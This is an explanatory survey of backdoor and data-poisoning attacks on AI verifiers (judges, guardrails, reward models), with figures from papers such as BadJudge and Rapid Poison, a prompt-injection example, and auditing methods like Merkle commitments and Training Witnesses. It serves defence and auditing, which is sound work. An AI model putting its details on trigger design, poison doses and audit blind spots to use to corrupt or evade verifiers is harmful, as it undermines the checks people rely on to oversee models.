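# Detecting corrupted training or fine-tuning in AI models used as verifiers

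## Verifier models, corrupted training and three ways to check for it

A verifier is an AI model that outputs a verdict, which may be a score for an answer, a preference between two answers, a safety label, or a decision to accept or reject. Developers use verifiers to grade and train other models and to stop harmful text from reaching users. Verifiers learn their behaviour from data, so someone who tampers with that data, or with the training itself, can produce a verifier that gives sound verdicts on ordinary inputs and wrong ones on inputs the attacker chooses. This is harder to detect than plain incompetence because the tampered verifier performs well by most measures.

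### What verifiers do

The most familiar kind of verifier is the judge, a general language model that takes in a task and one or more answers and returns a score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a task description and two attempts, and asks it to score each attempt from 1 to 20. An ordinary judge keeps only the most likely score, which produced ties 27% of the time on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents. Kwok and colleagues instead average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, which separates many of the tied attempts. They reserve the word "verifier" for a model that confirms correctness in detail, and use "judge" for one that forms an overall opinion. For security, it is more useful to call both verifiers, because an attacker can corrupt both in the same ways.

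A reward model scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual process. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a second model then learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly. A safety filter is a separate model that labels a user's request, or the main model's reply, as harmful or harmless. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can target these filters too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

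Checkers of reasoning or code do more than give a single score. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), one language model breaks a proposed solution into claims, and others turn the claims into tests, run them and audit the results. Deterministic software then computes the verdict, so no language model in the system can award a pass by itself. This limits what one corrupted component can do, though it might still omit a crucial claim.

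A corrupted verdict does wider damage than a corrupted answer because it determines what happens to other answers and other models. The simplest case is selection, where whoever controls the verifier's choice decides which solution ships. Kwok and colleagues report that 98.9% of Terminal-Bench V2 tasks have at least one successful attempt on the leaderboard, and that their own system, which has a verifier pick among attempts, solves 86.5%. An attacker who supplies one attempt in twenty, and knows how to make the verifier favour it, gets that attempt selected every time.

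Using a corrupted verifier to train another model is worse, because the effect outlasts the verifier. Kwok and colleagues also used their verifier's scores as the reward for training a robot controller and a mathematics model, so each score influenced the weights of the model being trained. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a biased judge's preferences carried over into the models trained on them, even in subjects the attacker had not targeted. The attacker had altered the judge's scoring instructions rather than its training, but a judge with poisoned training would pass on its preferences in the same way. The survey also covers attacks on a judge's training, one of which required corrupting only 1% of the training data.

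### Training, and the ways into it

A model's behaviour is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running a batch of examples through the model, measuring how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting the weights slightly to shrink the gap. Pre-training does this on a very large and varied body of text. Fine-tuning continues it on a smaller set of examples for one job, such as telling safe code from unsafe code. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Resuming training exactly from a checkpoint requires the weights, the order of the data, the random seeds and the state of the optimizer, the routine that works out how far to move each weight.

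Poisoning means corrupting a model by altering its training data or labels. The open web is the most exposed place to do this. Vassilev and colleagues describe data sets that are lists of web addresses, where an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and put new content behind the old links. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A web attacker cannot, however, control whether the poisoned text survives filtering. For a verifier, this kind of corruption would usually arrive in the base model and would have to survive fine-tuning to be useful to the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which poisoning survived fine-tuning.

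Annotators, who write labels or compare answers, have much more direct influence on the verifier's verdicts. A reward model learns little from its fine-tuning except their comparisons, so an annotator who lies about which answer is better is training the verifier on false judgments. Banerjee and Aarne add that users outside the company can also feed false preferences into later training by coaxing a chatbot into bad replies and then pressing "thumbs up".

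The trainer, the party that trains or fine-tunes the verifier, has the most freedom. A dishonest trainer or a rogue employee can read the data filters and write poisoned examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, where a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when given a full description of the attack. The trainer can also corrupt the verifier without changing the data, so inspecting every training example would not reveal the attack. For example, neural network training often switches off random parts of the network at each step, a technique called dropout. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that manipulates only this randomness to lower accuracy on chosen categories.

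Finally, an attacker can leave the training alone and change the weights afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne worry less about crude edits, such as zeroing weights or adding noise, because these leave visible marks or cause a sudden jump in the model's error. They worry more about a swap, where an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the honest one. Edits can also be very small. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that changes only the numbers a language model uses to represent a single word.

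### Backdoors, biases and prompts that fool a clean model

The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs and is added during training or by editing the weights. The trigger is the feature of the input that activates the backdoor. Zhou and colleagues collect examples from text models, where a trigger can be the stray token "cf" in front of a film review, exclamation marks in place of full stops, or a question rewritten in mock-Shakespearean English. They consider triggers based on style and sentence structure stealthier, because the text contains no odd word for a reader to notice. Most of these examples come from classifiers and chatbots, but they don't depend on the type of model, and a verifier could learn to accept any solution that contains a certain phrase.

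Ordinary bias is an easier problem than a backdoor, which can stay dormant through repeated questioning. Language models that compare two answers tend to favour the one in a particular position on the page. Kwok and colleagues cancel this bias by arranging a round of comparisons in which each candidate appears once in each position, and anyone can detect it by swapping the order and asking again. Banerjee and Aarne similarly argue that repeated questions on sensitive topics will reveal political slant because it appears consistently.

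Some inputs can also fool a clean model. In prompt injection, for example, a submission might contain a line telling the judge to ignore its instructions and award full marks, and this works on some judges. An audit of the judge's training would rightly find nothing, because nobody tampered with it. A fooled clean model and a corrupted one differ in how they were trained, but they can look identical from outside. Vassilev and colleagues describe automated searches that find short strings which derail an untampered model on almost any request, and which often work on other models too. So a string that flips a verifier's verdicts is good reason to stop using the verifier on untrusted inputs, but it is weak evidence of sabotage. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a formal result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally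 in the data. Cryptographers have even built backdoors that provably escape whole classes of tests.

### A verifier bought from an outside trainer

Suppose a company lets AI agents write changes to its software and wants a verifier to accept or reject each change. It has no team that can train one, so it hires an outside trainer. The company chooses a freely available base model and supplies several thousand past changes that its engineers have labelled "accept" or "reject". The trainer fine-tunes the model and delivers the result. The verifier agrees with the engineers on 95% of 2,000 further changes that the trainer never saw.

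The trainer may have followed the contract exactly, or may have added 300 examples of harmful changes, each containing the same odd comment and labelled "accept". Anyone who knows the comment could then use it to get any change past the verifier. An attacker could also corrupt the verifier through the base model's web data, a disgruntled engineer among the labellers, or the server that holds the finished file.

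### Commitments and Merkle trees

The company's first problem is that the trainer controls the evidence. If suspicion arises in six months, the trainer can produce a clean data set and plausible checkpoints, and nobody can show that they are not the originals. A cryptographic commitment makes such a substitution detectable. It is a short fingerprint of a file, published early, that later shows whether the file has changed.

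The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one digit of one weight produces an unrelated string, and no one knows a practical way to find two different files with the same string. This makes the commitment binding, meaning that the trainer cannot publish the hash and later present a different file that matches it. A commitment should also be hiding, meaning that the published string reveals nothing about the contents. A hash alone does not hide contents that are easy to guess. If the trainer commits to a single verdict, an outsider can hash "accept" and "reject" and see which one matches. To prevent this, the trainer joins a long random string *r* to the message *m* and publishes H(*r* ‖ *m*), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". To open the commitment, the trainer reveals *r*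 and *m*, and anyone can recompute the hash.

A training run produces many files, and the trainer may not want to show all of them. A Merkle tree is a commitment to a whole list that allows the trainer to open one item at a time. Say the trainer in the example saved four checkpoints, from W0, the base model, to W3, the delivered verifier:

```
              root
            /      \
         h01        h23
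        /   \      /   \
      h0     h1  h2     h3
      |      |   |      |
      W0     W1  W2     W3
```

The trainer hashes each checkpoint, W0 to W3, to get h0 to h3. It then hashes h0 and h1 together to get h01, h2 and h3 together to get h23, and h01 and h23 together to get the root. The trainer sends only the root to the company. If an auditor, a party that checks the trainer's work, later asks for W2, the trainer hands over W2 and two hashes, h3 and h01. The auditor hashes W2 to get h2, combines it with h3 to get h23, combines h01 with h23, and compares the result with the published root. A match proves that W2 was the third item on the original list, and the auditor has seen only hashes derived from W0, W1 and W3.

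Each doubling of the list adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for about a million checkpoints needs twenty hashes. The IETF, which writes internet standards, specified a tree of this kind in 2021 for public logs of website certificates. That tree puts one byte in front of the data for a leaf and a different byte in front of the data for an inner node, which stops a cheat from passing off an inner node as an item on the list.

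### Three checks, three questions

A commitment shows whether the record has changed since the trainer published the root. In the example, it would expose a trainer who invents a clean data set after the fact, or someone who swaps the delivered file for another. It does not show whether the original record was clean, so a trainer who commits to the 300 poisoned examples on the first day still has a valid commitment.

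An auditor can check whether the trainer carried out the declared training by repeating it. The auditor starts from W1, runs the declared data and settings, and sees whether the result is W2. *OVIG* (2026) prepares for this by publishing Merkle roots of the starting model and the data set before training begins. It also fixes the seeds, data order and numerical precision so that a committee, several auditors who decide together, can rerun any step. *Training Witnesses* (2026) records fingerprints of the weights, optimizer state and data around each update, and only then randomly selects which updates to rerun. If the trainer had secretly mixed in the 300 examples, an honest rerun of an affected stretch should end at different weights. It is hard to know how large a difference to expect, because training involves randomness and even honest reruns may not match exactly. If the trainer had instead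 included the poisoned examples in the declared data, among thousands of others, the rerun would reproduce the backdoor and the training would pass the check.

Comparing outputs can test whether the finished model behaves like a clean one. The company might have a second trainer fine-tune another verifier on data from a different source, then give both models the same changes and investigate every disagreement. This needs no cooperation from the first trainer, and it could reveal poison that was already in the declared data. But the comparison will miss the poison unless some of the inputs contain the trigger or something close to it. The two verifiers may well also agree on the wrong verdict if both were built from the same compromised base model.

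The company's 95% score doesn't settle any of these questions. It can't show whether the trainer rewrote the record, and many different training runs, declared or not, would reach the same figure. It is also a poor guide to hidden behaviour, because a trigger has to be rare in normal use to escape notice, as Vassilev and colleagues point out. If the trigger comment turns up by chance in one change per million, a test of 2,000 changes has about a 1 in 500 chance of containing even one, and the resulting wrong verdict would move the score by a twentieth of a percentage point. That verdict would not stand out among the honest errors, since the verifier already disagrees with the engineers on about 100 of the 2,000 changes. In one of Kwok and colleagues' tests, even the best setting ranked the wrong attempt higher in roughly one pair out of five. Accuracy tests do catch cruder poisoning that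 makes a model worse overall, but a verifier with a rare hidden trigger could score 95% just as an honestly trained one could.

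## Controlled attacks on judge, guardrail and reward models

Most of the evidence that an attacker can build a hidden trigger into a judge comes from a single paper. Of the 45 studies that *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* selected from 863, only *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts a backdoor into a judge by poisoning its training. *BadJudge*'s main result is convincing for an attacker who controls the training, but there is much less evidence that weaker attackers can succeed or that the poisoned judges look normal.

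### Raising one model's marks

Tong and colleagues made their judge by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a freely available language model, on a public collection of graded answers. The judge writes feedback on an answer and then scores it from 1 to 5. In their scenario, the attacker also owns one of the models under evaluation and has trained it to put the trigger in every answer. The researchers tested the judge on that model's answers to 80 standard prompts. The answers were bad, and GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model used as a reference, gave them an average score of about 1.6.

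The team poisoned 10% of the judge's training data for attackers with three levels of access. An attacker who plants text on the web controls the text, but not its label or whether it enters the training set. A malicious annotator also controls the label. Someone who runs the training or distributes trained weights can also choose which examples to alter. The trigger was a rare word, a writing style or a sentence structure. The table gives the average score for the attacker's answers before and after the poisoning, with the share that received the top score afterwards in brackets.

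| Attacker controls | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 → 2.33 (1.3%) | 1.55 → 1.24 (0%) | 1.39 → 1.34 (0%) |
| Text and labels | 1.35 → 2.96 (25.0%) | 2.38 → 4.62 (85.0%) | 1.38 → 1.70 (10.0%) |
| Text, labels and choice of examples | 1.51 → 4.90 (93.8%) | 1.77 → 4.00 (62.5%) | 1.77 → 4.71 (87.5%) |

With full access, every trigger worked. The web attacker achieved much less than the abstract's "20% score inflation" implies. The rare word raised the score by one point on a five-point scale, which matches that figure, but the other two triggers slightly lowered the score. Even with the rare word, only about one answer in 80 got the top score. The small changes in the table may be noise, because the clean judge's average for the writing-style answers ranges from 1.55 to 2.38 between rows before any poisoning. More access usually meant more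 damage, but the writing-style trigger worked better for the annotator than for the attacker with full control.

The attack also worked on judges built on two other models, Qwen (90.0% top marks) and Llama 3 (78.8%). It was less reliable when the trigger was in the question (60.0%) or the scoring rubric (67.5%) instead of the answer. An attacker could also lower a rival's scores by training the judge to give triggered answers the lowest score. An attacker with full access got the judge to do this 96% to 100% of the time, but the clean judge had already given 69% to 81% of those answers the lowest score.

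Cutting the poison to 1% of the training data still left a strong backdoor. Tong and colleagues report a top-marks rate of 81.2% in their text and 76.3% in the detailed appendix table. The table also shows a much larger loss of clean accuracy than the text describes. In the text, clean accuracy drops by around 5 points, but in the table it halves, from 45.0% to 22.5%.

The paper's evidence of stealth is clean accuracy, which is a weak measure. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary answers on which the judge gives exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini, and the clean judge in the main experiment scored only 42.5%. With 80 answers, a change of 2.5 points is two answers. Based on the published figures, the 18 poisoned judges in the main results lost 5.5 points on average, although the text puts the loss at 2.6. One gained 12.5 points and another fell to 20.0%, the level expected from random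 scores. Some of these judges may have been well disguised, but this test can't establish that, because even the clean judge disagrees with GPT-4o-mini on most answers.

### Pairwise judges, guardrails and document rankers

A judge that picks the better of two answers was harder to corrupt discreetly. With full access and a rare-word trigger, the attack raised the judge's preference for the attacker's model over a Google model from 22.5% to 95.0%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 78.8% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A buyer with a labelled test set would have rejected that judge. The writing-style and sentence-structure triggers made the attacker's model lose more often. With an annotator's level of access, even the rare-word trigger did not help (27.5% before, 25.0% after).

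The guardrail attack looks stealthier. Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data for a small safety filter from the Llama family, and the filter then labelled 82.9% of toxic test prompts as safe (the abstract says 89%). The clean filter had labelled 45.0% as safe, so the backdoor added about 38 percentage points. Overall accuracy was 92.7% both before and after poisoning, so that score would not reveal the backdoor. It is odd that the clean filter could miss nearly half the toxic prompts and still score 92.7%. Perhaps the trigger word confuses even a clean filter, or most items in the accuracy test are harmless.

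The largest effect was on a reranker, a model that sorts documents by relevance before a chatbot reads them. Tong and colleagues poisoned 20,000 of its 200,000 training passages, and the reranker then put the attacker's document first for 96.9% of 6,980 queries, compared with 0.7% for a clean reranker. A standard measure of ranking quality fell from 0.226 to 0.205, which an operator might easily mistake for ordinary variation between training runs.

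### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Many defences clean up the input before the model sees it, for example by paraphrasing it or deleting unusual words. Tong and colleagues argue that this suits judges badly, because a judge is supposed to assess style as well as content. Paraphrasing changes the text being judged, and a filter that flags odd wording may penalise honest writers. They also rule out trigger search, which works backwards from a chosen output to an input pattern that forces it, because a judge writes free-form feedback along with its score, while a simple classifier has only a few outputs to try. This second objection seems hasty, since the score is still one of five numbers and a search could target it alone.

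None of the three methods tested for flagging triggered inputs was usable as it stood on the judge with full poisoning. The first looks for words whose removal makes the text much more predictable. It flagged 93.8% of the answers with the rare word, but also 82.5% of clean ones, though a different threshold might have helped. The second looks for words that cause abrupt changes inside the model, and it missed every rare-word and writing-style trigger. The third used a larger language model to check whether the judge's written feedback matched its score. It did worse than chance, flagging 77.5% of clean answers and a smaller share of triggered ones.

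Repairing the judge went better. Worked examples in the judge's prompt only cut the attacker's share of top marks from 93.8% to 75.0%. Further fine-tuning on clean data brought it down to 6.3%, though this requires data that the defender already trusts. The best result came from averaging the weights of two judges fine-tuned from the same base model:

merged weights = ½ × (weights of judge A) + ½ × (weights of judge B)

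Judge A, which scored answers, and judge B, which compared pairs of answers, both had backdoors. When the two were merged, the resulting judge gave none of the attacker's answers a top mark. The average score for those answers fell from 4.90 to 1.62, and clean accuracy rose from 45.0% to 53.8%. Tong and colleagues suggest that merging halves the changes made by each fine-tuning, which leaves each backdoor too weak to decide the verdict.

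The abstract's claim that merging reduces attack success to "near 0%" holds only for scoring. When the merged judge compared pairs, it still preferred the attacker's model 58.8% of the time, down from 95.0%. For the web attacker's weaker backdoor, merging raised that rate from 31.2% to 46.2%. Attackers may also adapt to the defence. The research that Tong and colleagues cite on dilution is about backdoor attacks against merged models.

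Averaging doesn't detect backdoors, even when it removes them completely. If the company in the earlier example merges its verifier with a second one and the backdoor disappears, the company still won't know that there was a backdoor, which of the two trainers cheated, or which harmful changes the old verifier accepted. It might keep buying from the same trainer. Comparing verdicts from before and after the merge could reveal the tampering, but only if some inputs contained the trigger.

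### Poison that arrives through a guardrail's updates

The strongest attackers in *BadJudge* control labels. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who has much less access, against Rapid Response, a method for keeping guardrails up to date. When someone finds a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot past its safety rules, a language model writes variations on it and the developer retrains the guardrail to recognise them. The attacker can only submit jailbreaks, and has no access to the harmless examples, the labels or the weights. But a doctored submission can corrupt the variations the language model writes.

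The test guardrail was LlamaGuard 4, a 12-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta, which the team retrained on 6,000 examples. Eighteen doctored submissions were enough to poison 1% of those examples. One version of the attack makes the guardrail block harmless requests that the attacker chooses. The poisoned guardrail blocked 100% of multiple-choice questions when those were the target. When the target was requests that mentioned ChatGPT, it blocked 95% of them and fewer than 12% of requests that mentioned rival chatbots. Across five targeted school and university subjects, the false alarm rate averaged 77.8%, compared with 4.7% for other subjects. Clean guardrails raised almost no false alarms.

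The other version makes the guardrail allow harmful requests that mention a chosen topic. Huang and colleagues trained the guardrail until it caught at least 90% of held-out examples of each jailbreak type. At the same 1% dose, it still missed up to 96% of harmful requests that mentioned the topic, including jailbreaks of those types. This is more worrying than the guardrail result in *BadJudge* because the attacker is an ordinary user and the guardrail had passed a sensible test.

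The people who ran the training in this scenario did so honestly, so replaying it would only reproduce the flaw. Detecting the flaw requires inspecting the data or testing the finished model. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, covers this kind of failure by including models that label harmful prompts as safe when a trigger is present.

### Reward models and preference labels

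The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) traces the idea of a backdoored reward model to early experiments by Rando and Tramèr, among others. A few poisoned comparisons made the reward model give higher scores to bad answers when a certain phrase was present, and the language model trained on those scores learned the same trigger. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoning 1% to 5% of the data was enough in this early work.

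Those attacks relied on fixed triggers such as the word "SUDO", which a reader of the training data might notice. Dutta and colleagues used an angry tone as the trigger instead. Their poisoned language model gives harmful answers to violent requests written in angry language, including phrasings it never saw in training. They attacked the language model rather than a reward model, but both learn from the same kind of comparisons. If a reward model can also learn such a trigger, a search for one suspicious string would not find it.

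How many labels does an attacker have to change? Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derive a minimum for a simplified version of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Training settles where the gradient, the combined pull of all the examples on the weights, is zero. Let *g* be the pull that the clean data would exert at the weights the attacker wants. The attacker has to cancel *g* by flipping labels, that is, by swapping which answer counts as better. In the simplified model each flip adds a fixed pull of at most 2β, where β is a training setting, so

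number of flips ≥ ‖*g*‖ / 2β

where ‖*g*‖ is the length of *g*. A bigger change in behaviour generally means a larger *g* and therefore more flips. Yang and colleagues show that flips have a similarly fixed effect on reward models whose score is a linear function of fixed features, so a bound of this kind should hold there too. Real reward models also learn their features, which the theory leaves out. The bound could tell a developer that an attack is impossible with a given number of flips, but not that one is possible. Deciding that is computationally hard in general.

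In practice the choice of labels matters more than the number. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons and looked inside them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that re-describes a model's internal activity as a small number of active "features", each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept. For each feature they compared its total activity on preferred answers (*h*⁺) with that on rejected ones (*h*⁻):

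*s* = (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻) / (*h*⁺ + *h*⁻ + *C*)

The constant *C* stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest values, positive or negative, for relevance to safety. Shi and colleagues kept 32 of them, including one for refusing to help with crimes and one for insults. Amplifying one safety feature fivefold raised the reward for preferred answers by 1.04 points on safety questions and 0.02 on ordinary chat, which suggests that the model uses this feature to judge safety.

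They used these features to find the comparisons from which a reward model learns the most about safety. Flipping the labels on the top 5% cut the larger reward model's safety score from 94.9 to 75.1, while its chat score rose from 89.1 to 90.5. Flipping a random 5% lowered the safety score only to 93.9. Flipping just the top 0.5%, roughly 500 labels, lowered it to 86.9. The attack uses no trigger, so a safety test would expose the damage, but a developer who tested only general chat would miss it.

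The same scores might help an auditor find flipped labels. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reverses the sign of a comparison's safety score, so the labels that do the most harm when flipped should end up at the bottom of the ranking. When Shi and colleagues removed the bottom 4% of comparisons, they got a small improvement, with the safety score rising to 96.5. But they used unmodified public data sets, not deliberately poisoned data. An auditor would also need features from a reward model that the poisoned labels had not distorted.

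### How many poisoned examples it takes

Most of these papers report poison as a percentage of the training data, which makes large training sets look safe. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained 72 language models of four sizes from scratch and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, the figure given earlier, the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models saw over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

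Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the result. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of around 50 poisoned examples for a similar backdoor, in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

None of these models was a verifier, but the results of attacks on verifiers are consistent with the same pattern. *Rapid Poison* poisoned 1% of the training data, or about 60 examples, which is close to that turning point. *BadJudge* never poisoned less than 1% of a training set of up to 100,000 examples, so even its smallest attack may have used far more than necessary. If the pattern also holds for code reviewers, the 300 bad examples in the company's verifier would be more than enough.

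Anthropic, which took part in the research, stresses that the backdoors were simple and had low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues also found that continued training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor, and they did not test whether one planted in pre-training would survive a commercial model's later training stages. That gap matters less for data poisoned by an annotator, because it enters at the end of training.

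Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts from a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on those lists, never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the fine-tuning data, the copy answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, adding correctly labelled images also raised a trigger's success rate, from 9.8% to 60.5%.

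Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that clean examples provide contrast. If every example contains the trigger, the model has no reason to connect the odd behaviour with the trigger instead of the task. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, show the model that the behaviour goes with the trigger. They did not test judges or reward models, but their explanation matters for auditors. An auditor who suspects one annotator might train a small model on that annotator's labels alone, see nothing wrong, and approve a batch that creates a backdoor once it is combined with the rest of the data.

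### How close the tests come to systems in use

None of these experiments attacked a verifier that other people were relying on. The closest link to a real system is Rapid Response, which Huang and colleagues report is part of Anthropic's production safeguards. The claim is credible because one of the lead researchers has an Anthropic affiliation. Huang and colleagues attacked their own copy of the method, which used Meta's classifier and generated the variations with Google's Gemini. The attack shows a weakness in the published design, but Anthropic's version may have protections that the copy lacked.

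Souly and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the percentage. The commercial service accepted the poisoned data and returned a model with a working backdoor. This result is well documented, with repeated runs. However, the model was a chatbot, not a verifier, and the researchers poisoned only their own version of it.

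Tong and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote on chatbot answers, as a case study, but they did not attack it. They calculated that 1% of its data would be 2,400 questions and 900 votes, and assumed that a judge trained on that data would behave like the one in their experiments. The leaderboard's own rankings come from human votes, so the threat is to judges that learn from those votes. Souly and colleagues similarly cite a careful estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that training sets take from Wikipedia. The estimate does not show that anyone has done so.

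## Commitments to the training record and what their proofs guarantee

The backdoors in *BadJudge* were strongest when the attacker ran the training, as an outside trainer does. A Merkle root stops that trainer from changing the record later, but it can't prove that the recorded training took place. Since 2021, researchers have been designing training records that are hard to fake. They built these schemes for models in general and did not test them on a judge, guardrail or reward model. The schemes should carry over to verifiers, which go through the same kind of training, but this is an inference.

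### Proof-of-Learning and how it broke

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to settle disputes over stolen models. A thief can copy a model's weights but has no record of the training that produced them. The owner therefore saves checkpoints during training, along with a list of the examples in each batch. An auditor picks some neighbouring checkpoints, reruns the training between them and compares the results with the saved weights. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the finished weights would take a thief at least as much computation as the original training.

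Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, found a more efficient way to forge a proof. An adversarial example is an input slightly adjusted to make a model misclassify it. Zhang and colleagues adjusted training examples in a similar way, until training on them produced whatever checkpoint they wanted. A forger can then invent the checkpoints and create data that leads from each one to the next, with much less computation than honest training requires. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) described further weaknesses.

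A more basic problem for detecting corrupted verifiers is that Jia and colleagues set out to stop cheats who use less computation than an honest trainer, while a trainer who plants a backdoor may be willing to use more. That trainer can train on poisoned data first, then take as long as necessary to find a clean-looking record that ends at the same weights. In the simplest version, the trainer claims that training started from the finished weights.

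### Deriving the random seed from the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took on this stronger cheat. They call their goal Proof-of-Training-Data. The trainer hands over the data, the settings and the checkpoints, and the auditor has to be able to tell whether this data really produced this model. Their main defence against invented records is to take the choice of random seed away from the trainer and compute it from the data:

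*s* = H( H(*d*₁) ‖ H(*d*₂) ‖ … ‖ H(*d*ₐ) ‖ *r* )

Here *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the training examples and H is a hash function. The trainer may choose *r*, a 32-bit number, so that it can run the same data more than once. The seed *s* determines the random starting weights and the order in which the model trains on the examples.

Changing one character in one example changes the seed, which reshuffles all the examples. This defeats the attack by Zhang and colleagues, because a forger has to know the current weights to make an example that moves them in the desired direction. Under the new rule, the forger must fix all the examples before learning their order, and so before knowing what the weights will be when each one is used. The rule also takes away most of the trainer's choice of random numbers, which matters because a trainer can plant some backdoors through those numbers alone.

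A fine-tuned verifier gets only part of this protection. Its starting weights come from the base model, so the seed can determine only the order of the data. Choi and colleagues describe their protocol as a set of heuristics and don't prove that it is secure.

### Testing what the model has just seen

Replaying training is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper sign that a checkpoint is genuine. They found that language models briefly overfit to whatever they have just seen. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they measure

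*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss of *W* on held-out data) − (loss of *W* on *d*)

where loss is the model's prediction error. A high *M* means that the model predicts *d* unusually well. On average *M* peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*, and then fades. An auditor can check whether each checkpoint shows this peak for the data that supposedly came just before it. Testing 1% of the examples costs about 1.3% of the original training.

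The team tried this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and found the same pattern in models of up to a billion parameters. The test detected a record combined from two different runs, because the later checkpoints showed no trace of the earlier data. It also detected checkpoints made by averaging two real ones, and could detect when a trainer had skipped part of the declared data.

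The memory test is good at catching a trainer who did less than promised, but it did not detect extra data, because an auditor can't measure how well a model remembers undisclosed examples. When the team secretly added 50% more text to one segment, or 5% programming code, the test showed nothing unusual. The weights did move further than normal in that segment, which would lead an auditor to replay it and find the mismatch. But backdoors usually come from extra training, and a few hundred poisoned examples might not move the weights enough to stand out. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot detect inserted backdoors.

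### Training Witnesses, step by step

*Training Witnesses*, by Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma, replaces occasional checkpoints with a signed record of every update. A protected program builds this record alongside the training.

1. The first entry contains a one-time number and hashes of the starting weights, the optimizer state and the training procedure.
2. Before each update, the program records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data.
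3. The trainer computes the update, and the program records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
4. The program computes a pseudorandom number from what it has just recorded. In about 1% of cases the number triggers a replay. The trainer can't cheat only when nobody is looking, because the decision depends on fingerprints of the finished update.
5. In a replay, the program reruns the declared procedure on the declared batch. It compares the weight fingerprint, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
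6. The program adds a hash of the previous entry and signs the new one with a key that it uses only once.

The auditor then checks that each update in the chain starts where the last one ended. The first entry must match the agreed starting point, and the delivered model must match a checkpoint in the chain.

The program computes the weight fingerprint at every update, so the calculation has to be fast. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the results. With *l* directions, a change to a row of the matrix can leave the results the same only if it alters at least *l* + 1 weights in that row. An attacker therefore can't change just one or two weights without altering the fingerprint.

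The data fingerprint also allows searches. The program hashes every run of *L* consecutive tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), so anyone who has a passage can hash it and look for a match. The company in the earlier example could check that its 2,000 test changes were not in the training data. It could also search for a suspicious comment, but only for its exact tokens, because any rewording changes the hash.

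### Completeness and soundness

Completeness means that honest training always passes. Soundness means that dishonest training rarely does. If τ is the chain and an invalid update is one that departs from the declared procedure, Liu and Sharma's two guarantees are

Pr[ accept | no invalid updates, and the delivered model is in τ ] = 1

Pr[ accept | at least *k* invalid updates ] ≤ ε^*k*

where ε is an upper limit on the chance that one invalid update escapes. A trainer who delivers a model that isn't in the chain at all has only a negligible chance of passing.

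If every replay exposed every invalid update, ε would be 0.99, and a trainer with 300 invalid updates would escape detection about 5% of the time. Liu and Sharma prove a far weaker limit. An attacker might change the weights while keeping their fingerprint and the optimizer state as expected, so that only the one randomly chosen weight can reveal the change. If the attacker altered 1,000 of 2 billion weights, the guaranteed chance of detection at that update would be 0.01 × 1,000 / 2,000,000,000, or five in a billion.

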